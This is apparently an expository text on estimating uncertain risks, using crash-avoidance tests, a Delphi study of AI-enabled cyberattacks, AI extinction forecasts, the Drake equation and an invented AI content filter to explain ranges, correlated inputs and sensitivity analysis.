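Kovaceva and colleagues combined tests of real equipment with simulation. Real tests are expensive, so there are usually few of them. Simulation can cover thousands of cases cheaply, but its results depend on how well the model matches reality.

They took 1,943 real crashes between a car and a cyclist or pedestrian and sorted them by type, such as a car turning left while a cyclist crosses from the left. For the types the system was meant to handle, they simulated each crash with the system added to the car and recorded whether the car still hit the person. They then compared the results with tests on a closed track, in which robots drove prototype cars towards dummies.

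To combine the results, they counted each simulated crash once and each track test w times. If the simulated car avoided a crashes and failed to avoid b, and the real car avoided s collisions in n tests, the estimated chance of avoiding a crash is roughly

(a + w × s) / (a + b + w × n)

The full method takes the simulation results as a starting belief and updates it with the track tests using Bayes' theorem. This also gives a range for the estimate. For the left-turn crashes at 15 km/h, the simulated car avoided 20 of 31. In the one track test at this speed, the car avoided the dummy. The estimate is 65% without the test, 67% if the test counts double, and 73% if it counts ten times.

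The data do not determine w. Kovaceva and colleagues argue that a real test deserves at least as much weight as a simulated one, and they used w = 2 for their main results. They also tried other values and calculated the share of deaths and serious injuries that the braking system would prevent.

| Weight of each test (w) | Serious injuries, cyclists | Deaths, cyclists | Serious injuries, pedestrians | Deaths, pedestrians |
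|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulation only) | 73% | 85% | 43% | 76% |
| 1 | 75% | 86% | 43% | 76% |
| 2 | 76% | 86% | 43% | 76% |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 45% | 76% |

Raising w from 0 to 10 reduces the share of serious cyclist injuries that the system fails to prevent from 27% to 20%. This change matters, though it is smaller than the range around the main result, which runs from 61% to 85%. The pedestrian figures hardly change, probably because only four of the braking tests involved a pedestrian dummy, while 32 involved a cyclist.

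The estimates always rise with w because the cars avoided the dummy in all 44 tests. Whenever every test succeeds, giving the tests more weight makes the safeguard look better. Such results may be common because, as Kovaceva and colleagues mention, the dummies are expensive and easily damaged, so projects have an incentive to run only the tests they expect to pass. An author who gives such tests a large weight counts the easy cases several times.

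A larger problem is that the two sources seem to disagree. In crashes where a car turns right across a cyclist going the same way, the simulated car avoided only 37%, while the real car avoided all six in its track tests. If 37% were the true chance under the test conditions, six successes out of six would happen about once in 400 attempts. The low speeds used in all these track tests probably don't explain the difference, because Kovaceva and colleagues found that the chance of avoiding such a crash depended only loosely on the car's initial speed. It seems more likely that the track was easier than the real crashes in some other way, or that the simulated system was worse than the prototype. If the track was easier, the author should mostly trust the simulation, and if the simulated system was worse, mostly the tests. No value of w can settle which explanation is right, so it is better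 to look for the cause of a disagreement like this before averaging the two results.

### Asking experts

When there is no similar setting and no useful test, authors often turn to experts. A Delphi study is a way of doing this in rounds, so that experts can learn from each other without simply following the most confident person in the room. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a study of this kind on how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks: Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It went as follows:

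1. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.
2. They split the risk into narrow questions about the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Each question gave a value for a world without useful AI and asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task.
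3. The experts answered alone, each giving a best guess, a range and reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop, led by people with a strong record in forecasting, and answered a second time alone.

The nine experts worked on only one scenario, in which a fairly capable criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). Even this would have required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, so the organisers left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

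Nobody knows the right answers, so Murray and colleagues could not check the experts' accuracy. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. If everyone has the same information, an expert who disagrees should be less sure of being right. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with disagreement, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so for some experts the width of the range had almost nothing to do with how far they were from the group. Those experts may have been overconfident, or they may have known something the others did not and been right to disagree with confidence. A high correlation doesn't prove accuracy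 either, because the whole group may be wrong.

Some answers were clearly mistakes or close to it. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every hacking task, however difficult. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, but a quantity can.

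SaferAI also wanted estimates for eight other scenarios, far more than it could ask nine people to make, so it had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and answer the same kind of questions. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies quantities together, two that are each 70% too low give a product 11 times too low. The total risk from the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the total from the simulated ones.

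It is unclear which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because five roles played by one model are likely to share the same errors. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes little sense because they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too. One human expert reviewed their estimates for implausible values.

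Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise readers not to use the exact numbers for decisions yet. This seems right. Their comparisons between scenarios are probably more useful than the totals, but for eight of the nine scenarios those comparisons depend on the simulated experts.

Splitting a risk into narrow questions makes it easier for experts to answer and more likely that they have the same situation in mind, but it can miss how the pieces affect each other. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total damage directly can account for these effects, but a formula that multiplies separate answers omits them unless someone builds them in. Experts could also agree on every piece and still reject the total because they disagree with the formula,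 which the organisers chose. Asking them for a direct estimate of the total as well would at least reveal this disagreement.

### The case against giving a number

All of these methods need a similar case, a test, a model or relevant expertise to start from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of AI causing human extinction has no such starting point. They object to using these probabilities in public policy, but not to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

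Narayanan and Kapoor start with past cases. An unusual event always has several possible reference classes. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

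An accepted theory can sometimes help estimate the risk of events nobody has observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. They can use that pattern to estimate how often larger asteroids hit. No comparable theory exists for how AI and its regulation will develop.

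The remaining source of values is the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely from person to person. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these estimates are guesses, and that expressing them as numbers gives them undeserved authority.

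A good track record normally helps to decide whom to believe, but they argue that it can't do so for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. In the least favourable comparison, where the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better by the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, still far more than anyone will answer.

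The argument is strong for extinction risk, but it doesn't extend to every risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. SaferAI used historical data on cyberattacks in its estimates for a world without AI, and a company can count at least some of the harmful requests its assistant receives.

Some decisions come out the same across a wide range of estimates. If a precaution were worth taking at any extinction risk above 0.01%, both medians in the tournament would be high enough to justify it. But this helps only if the forecasts are related to the actual risk in some way, which is the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, in which case the medians may partly reflect who took part.

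### The case for giving one anyway

One reply is that numbers expose disagreement. Two people may agree that AI will "significantly" increase cyberattacks when one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold increase. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong than vague words, which is one reason Murray and colleagues prefer them.

Nuclear power gives this reply some support, because one early risk analysis was useful even though its totals were in doubt. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that estimated the probability of serious reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected them. But the study had also found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults rather than the major failures that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, began with faults of this kind.

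However, the benefit came from breaking the risk into parts. If two people give only their overall probabilities of extinction, readers can see that they disagree but not why. In the 2022 tournament, participants exchanged their numbers and reasons for months, and few changed their minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The reply therefore supports publishing the parts of an estimate more than the total.

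Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to decide, so they rely on an unstated guess. Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, gives a well-known defence of invented numbers. He had used weights that rated life in North Korea as 37% as good as life in the First World, and he found them interesting even though he did not believe they were objectively correct.

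The invented filter shows how a made-up number can improve a judgement. With the assumed p, only about one in 1,250 blocked requests is harmful, even though the filter catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones. Someone who heard only those two rates might think that most blocked requests are harmful. If the guess for p is ten times too low, the correct figure is still only about one in 125, so even a poor guess combined with correct arithmetic is much better here than an impression formed without either.

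This works because the other inputs are known and the answer stays small even if p is badly wrong. If the company had no idea whether p was one in a billion or one in ten, its estimate could be almost anything, and assuming 10 per million would only hide that uncertainty.

A company can't avoid deciding. If it releases the assistant without the filter to save money, it is acting as if p were below 2.5 per million, provided that it accepts the other values. But without claiming to know p, it can publish the break-even value and explain why it thinks the true value is higher or lower. This answers much of Alexander's concern because it makes the assumption public. It also partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify costly policies with reasons the public can examine, which a bare probability does not provide.

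### When to decline

An author should decline to give a value when the plausible range is wide enough to change the decision and the evidence does not favour any part of it. Any single value would look better supported than it is. The case for declining is stronger if other people are likely to quote the number without its explanation, since later estimates can easily start from a published guess. For example, one proposal for AI risk thresholds deliberately gave no figure for biological risk.

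A low-quality number is still worth giving if it mainly shows how a calculation works, or if the conclusion holds across the whole plausible range. An estimate can also be useful with one input left out. Suppose some of the requests the filter stops could help someone start an epidemic. Nobody could give a defensible average for H, because the harm from one answer could be nothing or trillions of dollars. But the filter's cost of $2,500 per harmful answer prevented does not depend on H, and most people would accept that price.

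If such requests are as rare as one in a billion, the cost rises to $25 million for each one stopped. Whether the filter is worth that much depends on how often an answer would lead to an epidemic, which the company does not know. It should publish the $25 million figure, say that it has no estimate of the harm, and explain its decision to install the filter or leave it out.

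## From single values to ranges

An author who gives a value for an uncertain input can also say how far off it might be, but this helps only if the author carries the uncertainty through to the result. Many authors instead multiply their central values (the single value chosen for each input) and report one number. The filter's ratio is 4 whether the company knows every input to within 10% or could be wrong about each by a factor of ten.

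### Ranges for the filter

Suppose the company holds e at 80% and gives each of the other inputs a 90% range, meaning it thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. These ranges are invented, like the central values.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Factor either way | Logarithm of the factor (base 10) | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
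| p | 10 per million | 1 to 100 per million | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| H | $10,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| f | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| v | $2 | $0.50 to $8 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Each central value is the same factor away from both ends of its range. A lognormal distribution has this kind of symmetry. It describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quantity can't be negative, and it is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it.

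The company also assumes that the inputs are independent. Taking logarithms turns the formula for the ratio R into a sum:

log R = log p + log e + log H − log f − log v

When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. In a normal distribution, the ends of the 90% range are always 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so the squares in the last column also add. Their sum is 2.85, with p and H contributing most. The square root is 1.69, the logarithm of about 48.8. R therefore has a median of 4 and a 90% range from 4 / 48.8 to 4 × 48.8, or about 0.08 to 195.

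On the log scale, the break-even ratio of 1 lies 0.59 standard deviations below the middle of the distribution, which gives a 28% chance that R is below 1 and the filter costs more than it saves. A company that had seen only the single value of 4 would probably have expected a safer margin.

When the inputs have distributions of different shapes, there is usually no such short formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For the filter, 10,000 draws would reproduce the 28% to within about one percentage point. Murray and colleagues use this method in their risk models, with distributions fitted to experts' answers.

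The range for H covers uncertainty about the *average* harm from a harmful answer, and the harm from individual answers will vary much more. Murray and colleagues describe the same limit in their method. Their distributions cover only the experts' uncertainty about averages, so they expect the method to underestimate total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the damage. They recommend modelling such events separately.

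### Three headline figures from the same assumptions

The same ranges give at least three single numbers that an author could use to summarise R.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median of R | 4 | Which ratio is the true one equally likely to be above or below? |
| Mean benefit / mean cost | 12 | How does the expected benefit compare with the expected cost? |
| Mean of R | 65 | If the company spent a fixed sum, how much benefit would it expect per dollar? |

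The second figure is higher than the first because a few very high values pull the mean of a lognormal distribution above its median. For a million requests, the mean benefit is about $568,000 and the mean cost is $46,000, compared with $80,000 and $20,000 from the central values. The expected net benefit is therefore about $522,000, nearly nine times the $60,000 calculated earlier. About 63% of the expected benefit comes from the highest 5% of possible benefits, where p and H tend to be high together, so the estimate depends heavily on values the company thinks are unlikely.

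A company that cares about its average gain or loss should use the ratio of means to decide whether to install the filter, because this ratio is above 1 exactly when the expected net benefit is positive. The mean of R does not have this property, as inverting the ratio shows. Under the same assumptions, the mean of benefit divided by cost is 65, but the mean of cost divided by benefit is about 4.1, which makes the filter seem to cost about four times what it saves.

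Health economists have had the same problem with the cost of a treatment per unit of health gained. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) compared the ratio of means with the mean of the ratios when a model's inputs are uncertain. They showed that the ratio of means follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, and found that the mean of the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes a ratio of differences in means as the field's standard measure and presents net benefit as an alternative without the ratio's statistical difficulties.

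A reply to the forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* argues instead that people should average effect per unit of cost, because that is what matters. This is right for a donor who will spend exactly $20,000 and doesn't know how much each dollar will buy. But the company switches the filter on and bears whatever the wrong blocks cost, rather than setting that amount in advance. The mean of R would be the right figure only if the company kept the filter running until the wrong blocks had cost a set amount, which could take a very long time if they turned out to be cheap.

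*Protocol for the PINCER trial*, a plan for a study of prescribing errors, notes that the ratio of two distributions need not have a finite mean. A ratio can lack one when its denominator may be close to zero. A simulation will still print an average, but that average will not converge as the number of draws grows. The mean of R exists for the filter, but an estimate of it from 10,000 draws would still have a standard error of about 11.

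### Inputs that move together

So far the inputs have been treated as independent, but p and H both depend on what the company counts as harmful. Under a broad definition, harmful requests are more common and usually less serious than under a narrow one. If the company is unsure which definition its sources used, it should pair a high p with a low H.

Suppose the correlation between the logarithms of p and H is −0.7. (A correlation of −1 would mean one always falls in step as the other rises.) The 90% range for R narrows to about 0.25 to 64, because an error in one input partly cancels an error in the other. The chance that R is below 1 falls from 28% to 21%.

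The expected benefit also falls, from $568,000 to $144,000 per million requests. Most of the earlier figure came from cases where p and H were both high, and the correlation of −0.7, which is also assumed, makes those cases rare. The ratio of means drops from 12 to 3.1, while the median of R remains 4. An unstated assumption of independence can therefore change the expected benefit fourfold.

Positive correlation between two inputs that are multiplied together raises the expected result. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the link between the number of attackers and an attack's chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attackers, each with either a 1% or a 3% chance of success, and all these values are equally likely. If the two inputs are independent, the expected number of successes is 4. If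 the higher number of attackers always comes with the higher chance of success, the expected number is 5.

They do handle some other links. When one cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several steps of an attack, their simulation can draw a value for that cause first and then values for the steps that depend on it. They also take all the values in a draw from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, those answers stay together.

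Dependence matters most when several safeguards have to fail together. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But the filters may share training data or all perform poorly in a rare language, and then they will often miss the same requests.

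Engineers can include this with a simple method called the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into a share β with a common cause and an independent remainder. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes the common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests a calculation method that uses this model.

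With β at 10%, the common cause lets 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful requests past all three filters. Each filter independently misses another 9%, which adds 0.09³, or 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent filters. A fourth filter with the same weakness would barely help, since the 1% would still get through. Even if only 1% of the misses had a common cause, the total would be 0.2%, twice the figure for independent filters.

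The model is crude, since a real common cause might defeat two filters but not the third. The 10% is also a guess until someone runs the same harmful requests through all three filters and counts how often they all miss together. The company can do this before release, but the result will apply only to the kinds of request tested.

### What ranges did to the Drake equation

A well-known example of what ranges can change comes from the search for life elsewhere. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that people could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

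N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three are the fractions of those habitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how many years a detectable civilization lasts. Many authors have put single values into this equation and obtained a large N. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between such estimates and the absence of any sign of other civilizations.

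Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the conflict comes from using single values. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Someone who uses the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gets a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

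The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The spread around that average is different. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and some draws with thousands of civilizations balance the many draws with few. The median is only about 9. Using the midpoints therefore gives the correct average but a very wrong estimate of the chance that there are no civilizations.

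Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. In the first, they collected published values for each factor, picked one per factor at random, multiplied the picked values, and repeated this many times. In the second, they chose their own distribution for each factor.

| | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
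| Their own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

N here is an expected number, so a value below 1 means that our galaxy probably has no other civilization. Of the published estimates of N, 64% were above 100, and any of those, taken at face value, would make an empty galaxy practically impossible. With either set of distributions, an empty galaxy would not be very surprising. The paper describes this result as a statement about the state of knowledge, not a new measurement.

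The second row depends mostly on the distribution assumed for how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used a lognormal with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They defend the width with arguments from chemistry, for example that the rate of some reactions might fall exponentially with the size of the molecules. They chose a high median to make their conclusion harder to reach, and report that raising it by another ten orders of magnitude has little effect.

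The width of the distribution matters much more. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, there is a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets. With a standard deviation of 5, which would still be enormous in most fields, the chance is 2%. The 52% figure therefore depends on choosing a standard deviation of 50, though the argument against single values does not.

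### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that a writer using the name Froolow entered in a 2022 contest, applies the same method to the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Froolow used Joseph Carlsmith's model, which breaks the catastrophe into six steps that all have to happen. For example, building safe systems has to be much harder than building unsafe ones, and an AI that seeks power has to succeed in disempowering humanity. In a survey, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

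Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each with one respondent's answer picked at random for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and the headline estimate was 1.6%.

The essay explains the low results with a simple case. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of about 5%. If one step comes out at 10% instead, the risk falls below 1%, and no other step can make up for it, because a probability can't go above 100%. Raising another step from 60% to 100% only brings the risk back to 1.3%.

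This explains why so many of the simulated risks are low, but it does not show that the risk is 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds and so gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average, putting it above 1.6%.

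The choice of average matters when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boilers. Half have a hidden defect that gives them a 20% chance of failing this year, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. For a boiler picked at random, the chance of failure is the ordinary average, about 10%, so the insurer should expect about 100 claims. An insurer who set premiums using the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a 1.6% chance, would expect 16 claims and lose a lot of money.

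A distribution over a quantity, such as the number of civilizations, can show something that its mean doesn't, such as a good chance of zero, but a distribution over the probability of one event reduces to a single probability when someone has to bet on it. Sandberg and colleagues' 21.45% is an ordinary average, over all the draws, of the chance that the galaxy is empty. The matching figure for AI risk would be the average of the simulated risks. If the steps are independent, using a range for each input instead of its mean doesn't change that average, which is still the product of the mean answers.

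Froolow replies in part that the whole distribution matters more than any single average. If the true risk is either very low or very high, finding out which would be very valuable, and the best policy in one case may be a poor one in the other. This is a good argument, but it requires that the spread reflects facts someone could discover. In the survey, the spread reflects disagreement between 42 people. If half of them say 1% and half say 99%, the true risk need not be either.

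The simulation also combines answers that no respondent gave together. If one respondent says 90% for each of two steps and another says 10% for each, multiplying each respondent's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Picking each step's answer at random from either respondent gives an average of 25%. The essay itself describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Drawing all six answers from one respondent at a time, as Murray and colleagues do with their experts, would have avoided this problem.

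### The distribution is an assumption too

Replacing a single value with a distribution requires more assumptions. For the filter, the company had to invent both ends of four ranges, choose the lognormal shape, and assume that the inputs were independent. The resulting 28% chance of a loss looks like a number an insurer would calculate from records, so a critic could reasonably say that it makes the guesswork harder to see than the original figure of 4 did.

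Sandberg and colleagues answer that a single value is also a distribution, with all the probability on one number, which implies complete certainty. A rough range is a weaker claim and usually closer to the truth. This argument supports using ranges but doesn't justify any particular distribution shape. Some methods therefore let the author assume less.

The simplest method is to use plain intervals, which give each input a lowest and a highest value but no probabilities. Combining the least favourable ends of the filter's ranges gives an R of 0.002, and combining the most favourable gives 8,000. These limits require no assumptions about the shape of the inputs' distributions or how the inputs depend on each other. The decision would be easy if both limits were above 1, but they fall on either side of it. They also don't show whether a ratio of 4 is more plausible than one of 4,000.

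The limits are also only as reliable as the ranges. The company gave each input a 10% chance of falling outside its range, so the chance that all four fall inside is 66% if the inputs are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not.

With probability bounds, an author makes only the probability assumptions they are willing to defend and leaves the rest open. Suppose the company trusts its distributions for the benefit and the cost but does not know how the two are related. For a million requests, there is an 82% chance that the cost is below $66,000 and a 54% chance that the benefit is above it. These percentages add up to 136%, so there is at least a 36% chance that both are true, however the cost and benefit are related. When both are true, the filter's benefit exceeds its cost, so the chance of a loss is at most 64%. A similar argument shows that it is at least 0.4%.

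The 28% was only one point in that wide range, and it came from assuming independence. With a range, the company no longer has a single probability to act on. It could narrow the range by finding out how the benefits and drawbacks are related, such as whether the products that attract the most harmful requests also have the most wrong blocks.

The company could also use a set of probability distributions and accept a conclusion only if every distribution in it supports that conclusion. The set might include one distribution with a median p of 2 per million, as for its office assistant, and another with a median of 40 per million, as for the public chatbot. With everything else unchanged, the chance of a loss is 54% under the first and 12% under the second. The ratio of mean benefit to mean cost is 2.5 under the first and 49 under the second, so a company that decides by expected value would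 install the filter either way.

If the company adds a version of the first distribution with the correlation of −0.7 between p and H, the ratio of means for that version is only 0.6, and the company can no longer draw a conclusion from the set. Someone also has to choose which distributions to include, and one extreme choice can prevent any conclusion. Murray and colleagues note that calculations with imprecise probabilities can also take a great deal of computing, and they use ordinary distributions instead. For a model as small as the filter's, the computing is trivial, and the company can learn from the conflicting results that it should find out whether the more common harms really are the smaller ones before it relies on the expected benefit.

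## Sensitivity analysis: which assumptions decide the answer

The invented filter has a 28% chance of costing more than it saves. To find out which inputs it should worry about, the company can run a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the result changes when the inputs or the form of the model change. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish this from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is. Researchers often confuse the two. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 papers, and 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

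### One input at a time

The simplest method starts with every input at its central value. The analyst moves one input to each end of its range, records the results, and returns it to its central value before moving to the next. With the company's 90% ranges, the filter's ratio R changes as follows.

| Input | 90% range | R at the unfavourable end | R at the favourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 to 100 per million | 0.4 | 40 |
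| H | $1,000 to $100,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
| f | 0.2% to 5% | 0.8 | 20 |
| v | $0.50 to $8 | 1 | 16 |

Authors often draw such a table as a tornado chart, with one horizontal bar per input and the longest bar at the top. Here p or H alone could turn the filter into a clear loss. A high f would make it a slight loss, and a high v would only bring it to break-even. Readers can check each figure by hand and attribute any change in R to the one input that changed.

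Several inputs are likely to be wrong at once. If f is 2% and v is $4, both well inside their ranges, R is exactly 1, although neither change alone takes it below 2. The effects also aren't additive. For a million requests, raising either p or H tenfold adds $720,000 to the benefit, but raising both tenfold adds $7.92 million. Statisticians call the extra $6.48 million an interaction, which can't be detected by changing one input at a time.

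Saltelli and Annoni make this criticism geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Suppose a model has three inputs and each range is one side of a cube, so that every combination of values is a point in the cube. The method starts at the centre and steps towards the middle of each face, so it never gets near a corner. All its points lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube. With four inputs, as for the filter, the figure is 31%, and with ten it is 0.25%. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls even that a "very generous upper bound" because the method tests only points on a few lines through the ball.

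The unexplored space matters only if the true values might lie there and the model behaves differently there. Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for a linear model, where a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. The logarithm of R is linear in the logarithms of the inputs, so the table above ranks the filter's inputs correctly. But the table doesn't show the 28% chance of a loss, and few authors can count on such a simple model, since only about 7% of the models in the review were definitely linear.

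Even so, the method remains popular. Saltelli and colleagues found that 34% of the most cited papers from 19 fields moved one input at a time, while 41% varied the inputs together. Highly cited papers are probably better than average. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) found that 66% of 131 papers on valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment moved one input at a time, and only four used a method that explores all the inputs together.

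### All inputs at once

The opposite approach is to move every input to an end of its range. As the previous section showed, the filter's R is then 0.002 in the worst combination and 8,000 in the best. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are at least as favourable as in the best combination is one in 160,000.

Setting each of the four inputs to its low or high end gives 16 combinations, and the filter loses money in six of them. In four of the six, p and H are both low, and the filter loses money whatever f and v are. In the other two, only one of p and H is low, but f and v are both high. These combinations are more informative than the table of single changes because they show that the company should worry mainly about p and H being low *together*.

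Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so a model with ten inputs has 1,024. Analysts with larger models usually draw the input values at random, as in the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier, and then work out which inputs caused the spread in the results.

### Dividing up the variance

A common way to do this is with Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes them as the recommended practice in the field. Let Y be the result and X_i one of the inputs. The first-order index is

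S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the analyst fixes X_i at some value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this across the range of X_i. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that would disappear on average if someone learned the true value of X_i. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X_i. It includes all interactions involving X_i. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends the first-order index for ranking inputs and the total index for finding inputs that an author can safely fix at one value.

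For log R, dividing each square in the previous section's table of ranges by their sum, 2.85, gives 35% for p, 35% for H, 17% for f and 13% for v. The two indices agree here because log R is a sum, so its inputs don't interact. Whenever inputs do interact, the total indices add up to more than 1, as noted in *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025), a study of a cancer drug.

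The sensitivity indices depend heavily on which result is analyzed. The same ranges give the following indices for log R, R and the net benefit.

| Input | log R, both indices | R, first-order | R, total | Net benefit, first-order | Net benefit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 35% | 2% | 86% | 12% | 88% |
| H | 35% | 2% | 86% | 12% | 88% |
| f | 17% | 0.6% | 62% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
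| v | 13% | 0.4% | 51% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first-order indices for R add up to less than 6%. Nearly all the variance in R comes from rare draws in which several inputs are extreme together, so publishing only these indices would make every input look unimportant. f and v contribute almost nothing to the variance in net benefit, because the benefit varies by millions of dollars and the cost by much less.

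These columns are all correct, but variance is a poor guide to this decision. Most of the variance in net benefit comes from draws in which the net benefit is very large, and the company would install the filter in those cases anyway. The indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If p and H are correlated, as they might be when harm is not clearly defined, the variance can't be cleanly divided between them.

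### Break-even values

Break-even analysis concentrates on the point where the decision changes. For p, that point is the 2.5 per million given earlier, which comes from setting R to 1:

p = f × v / (e × H) = 0.01 × $2 / (0.8 × $10,000) = 2.5 per million

An author can then replace "the filter has a ratio of 4" with "the filter has a ratio of 1 or more if at least 2.5 requests per million would cause harm". The second form is often the best one for illustrative values, because the ratio of 4 depends on p being 10 per million, for which the author has no evidence. The second claim needs no value for p, and a reader who thinks the ratio is below 1 has to argue either that harmful requests are rarer than 2.5 per million or that one of the other four inputs is wrong.

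Every input has its own break-even value. R is a product with a central value of 4, so any one input can get worse by a factor of four, if the others stay fixed, before the filter is no longer worth using.

| Input | Central value | Break-even value | Chance that the true value is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 per million | 2.5 per million | 16% |
| H | $10,000 | $2,500 | 16% |
| f | 1% | 4% | 8% |
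| v | $2 | $8 | 5% |

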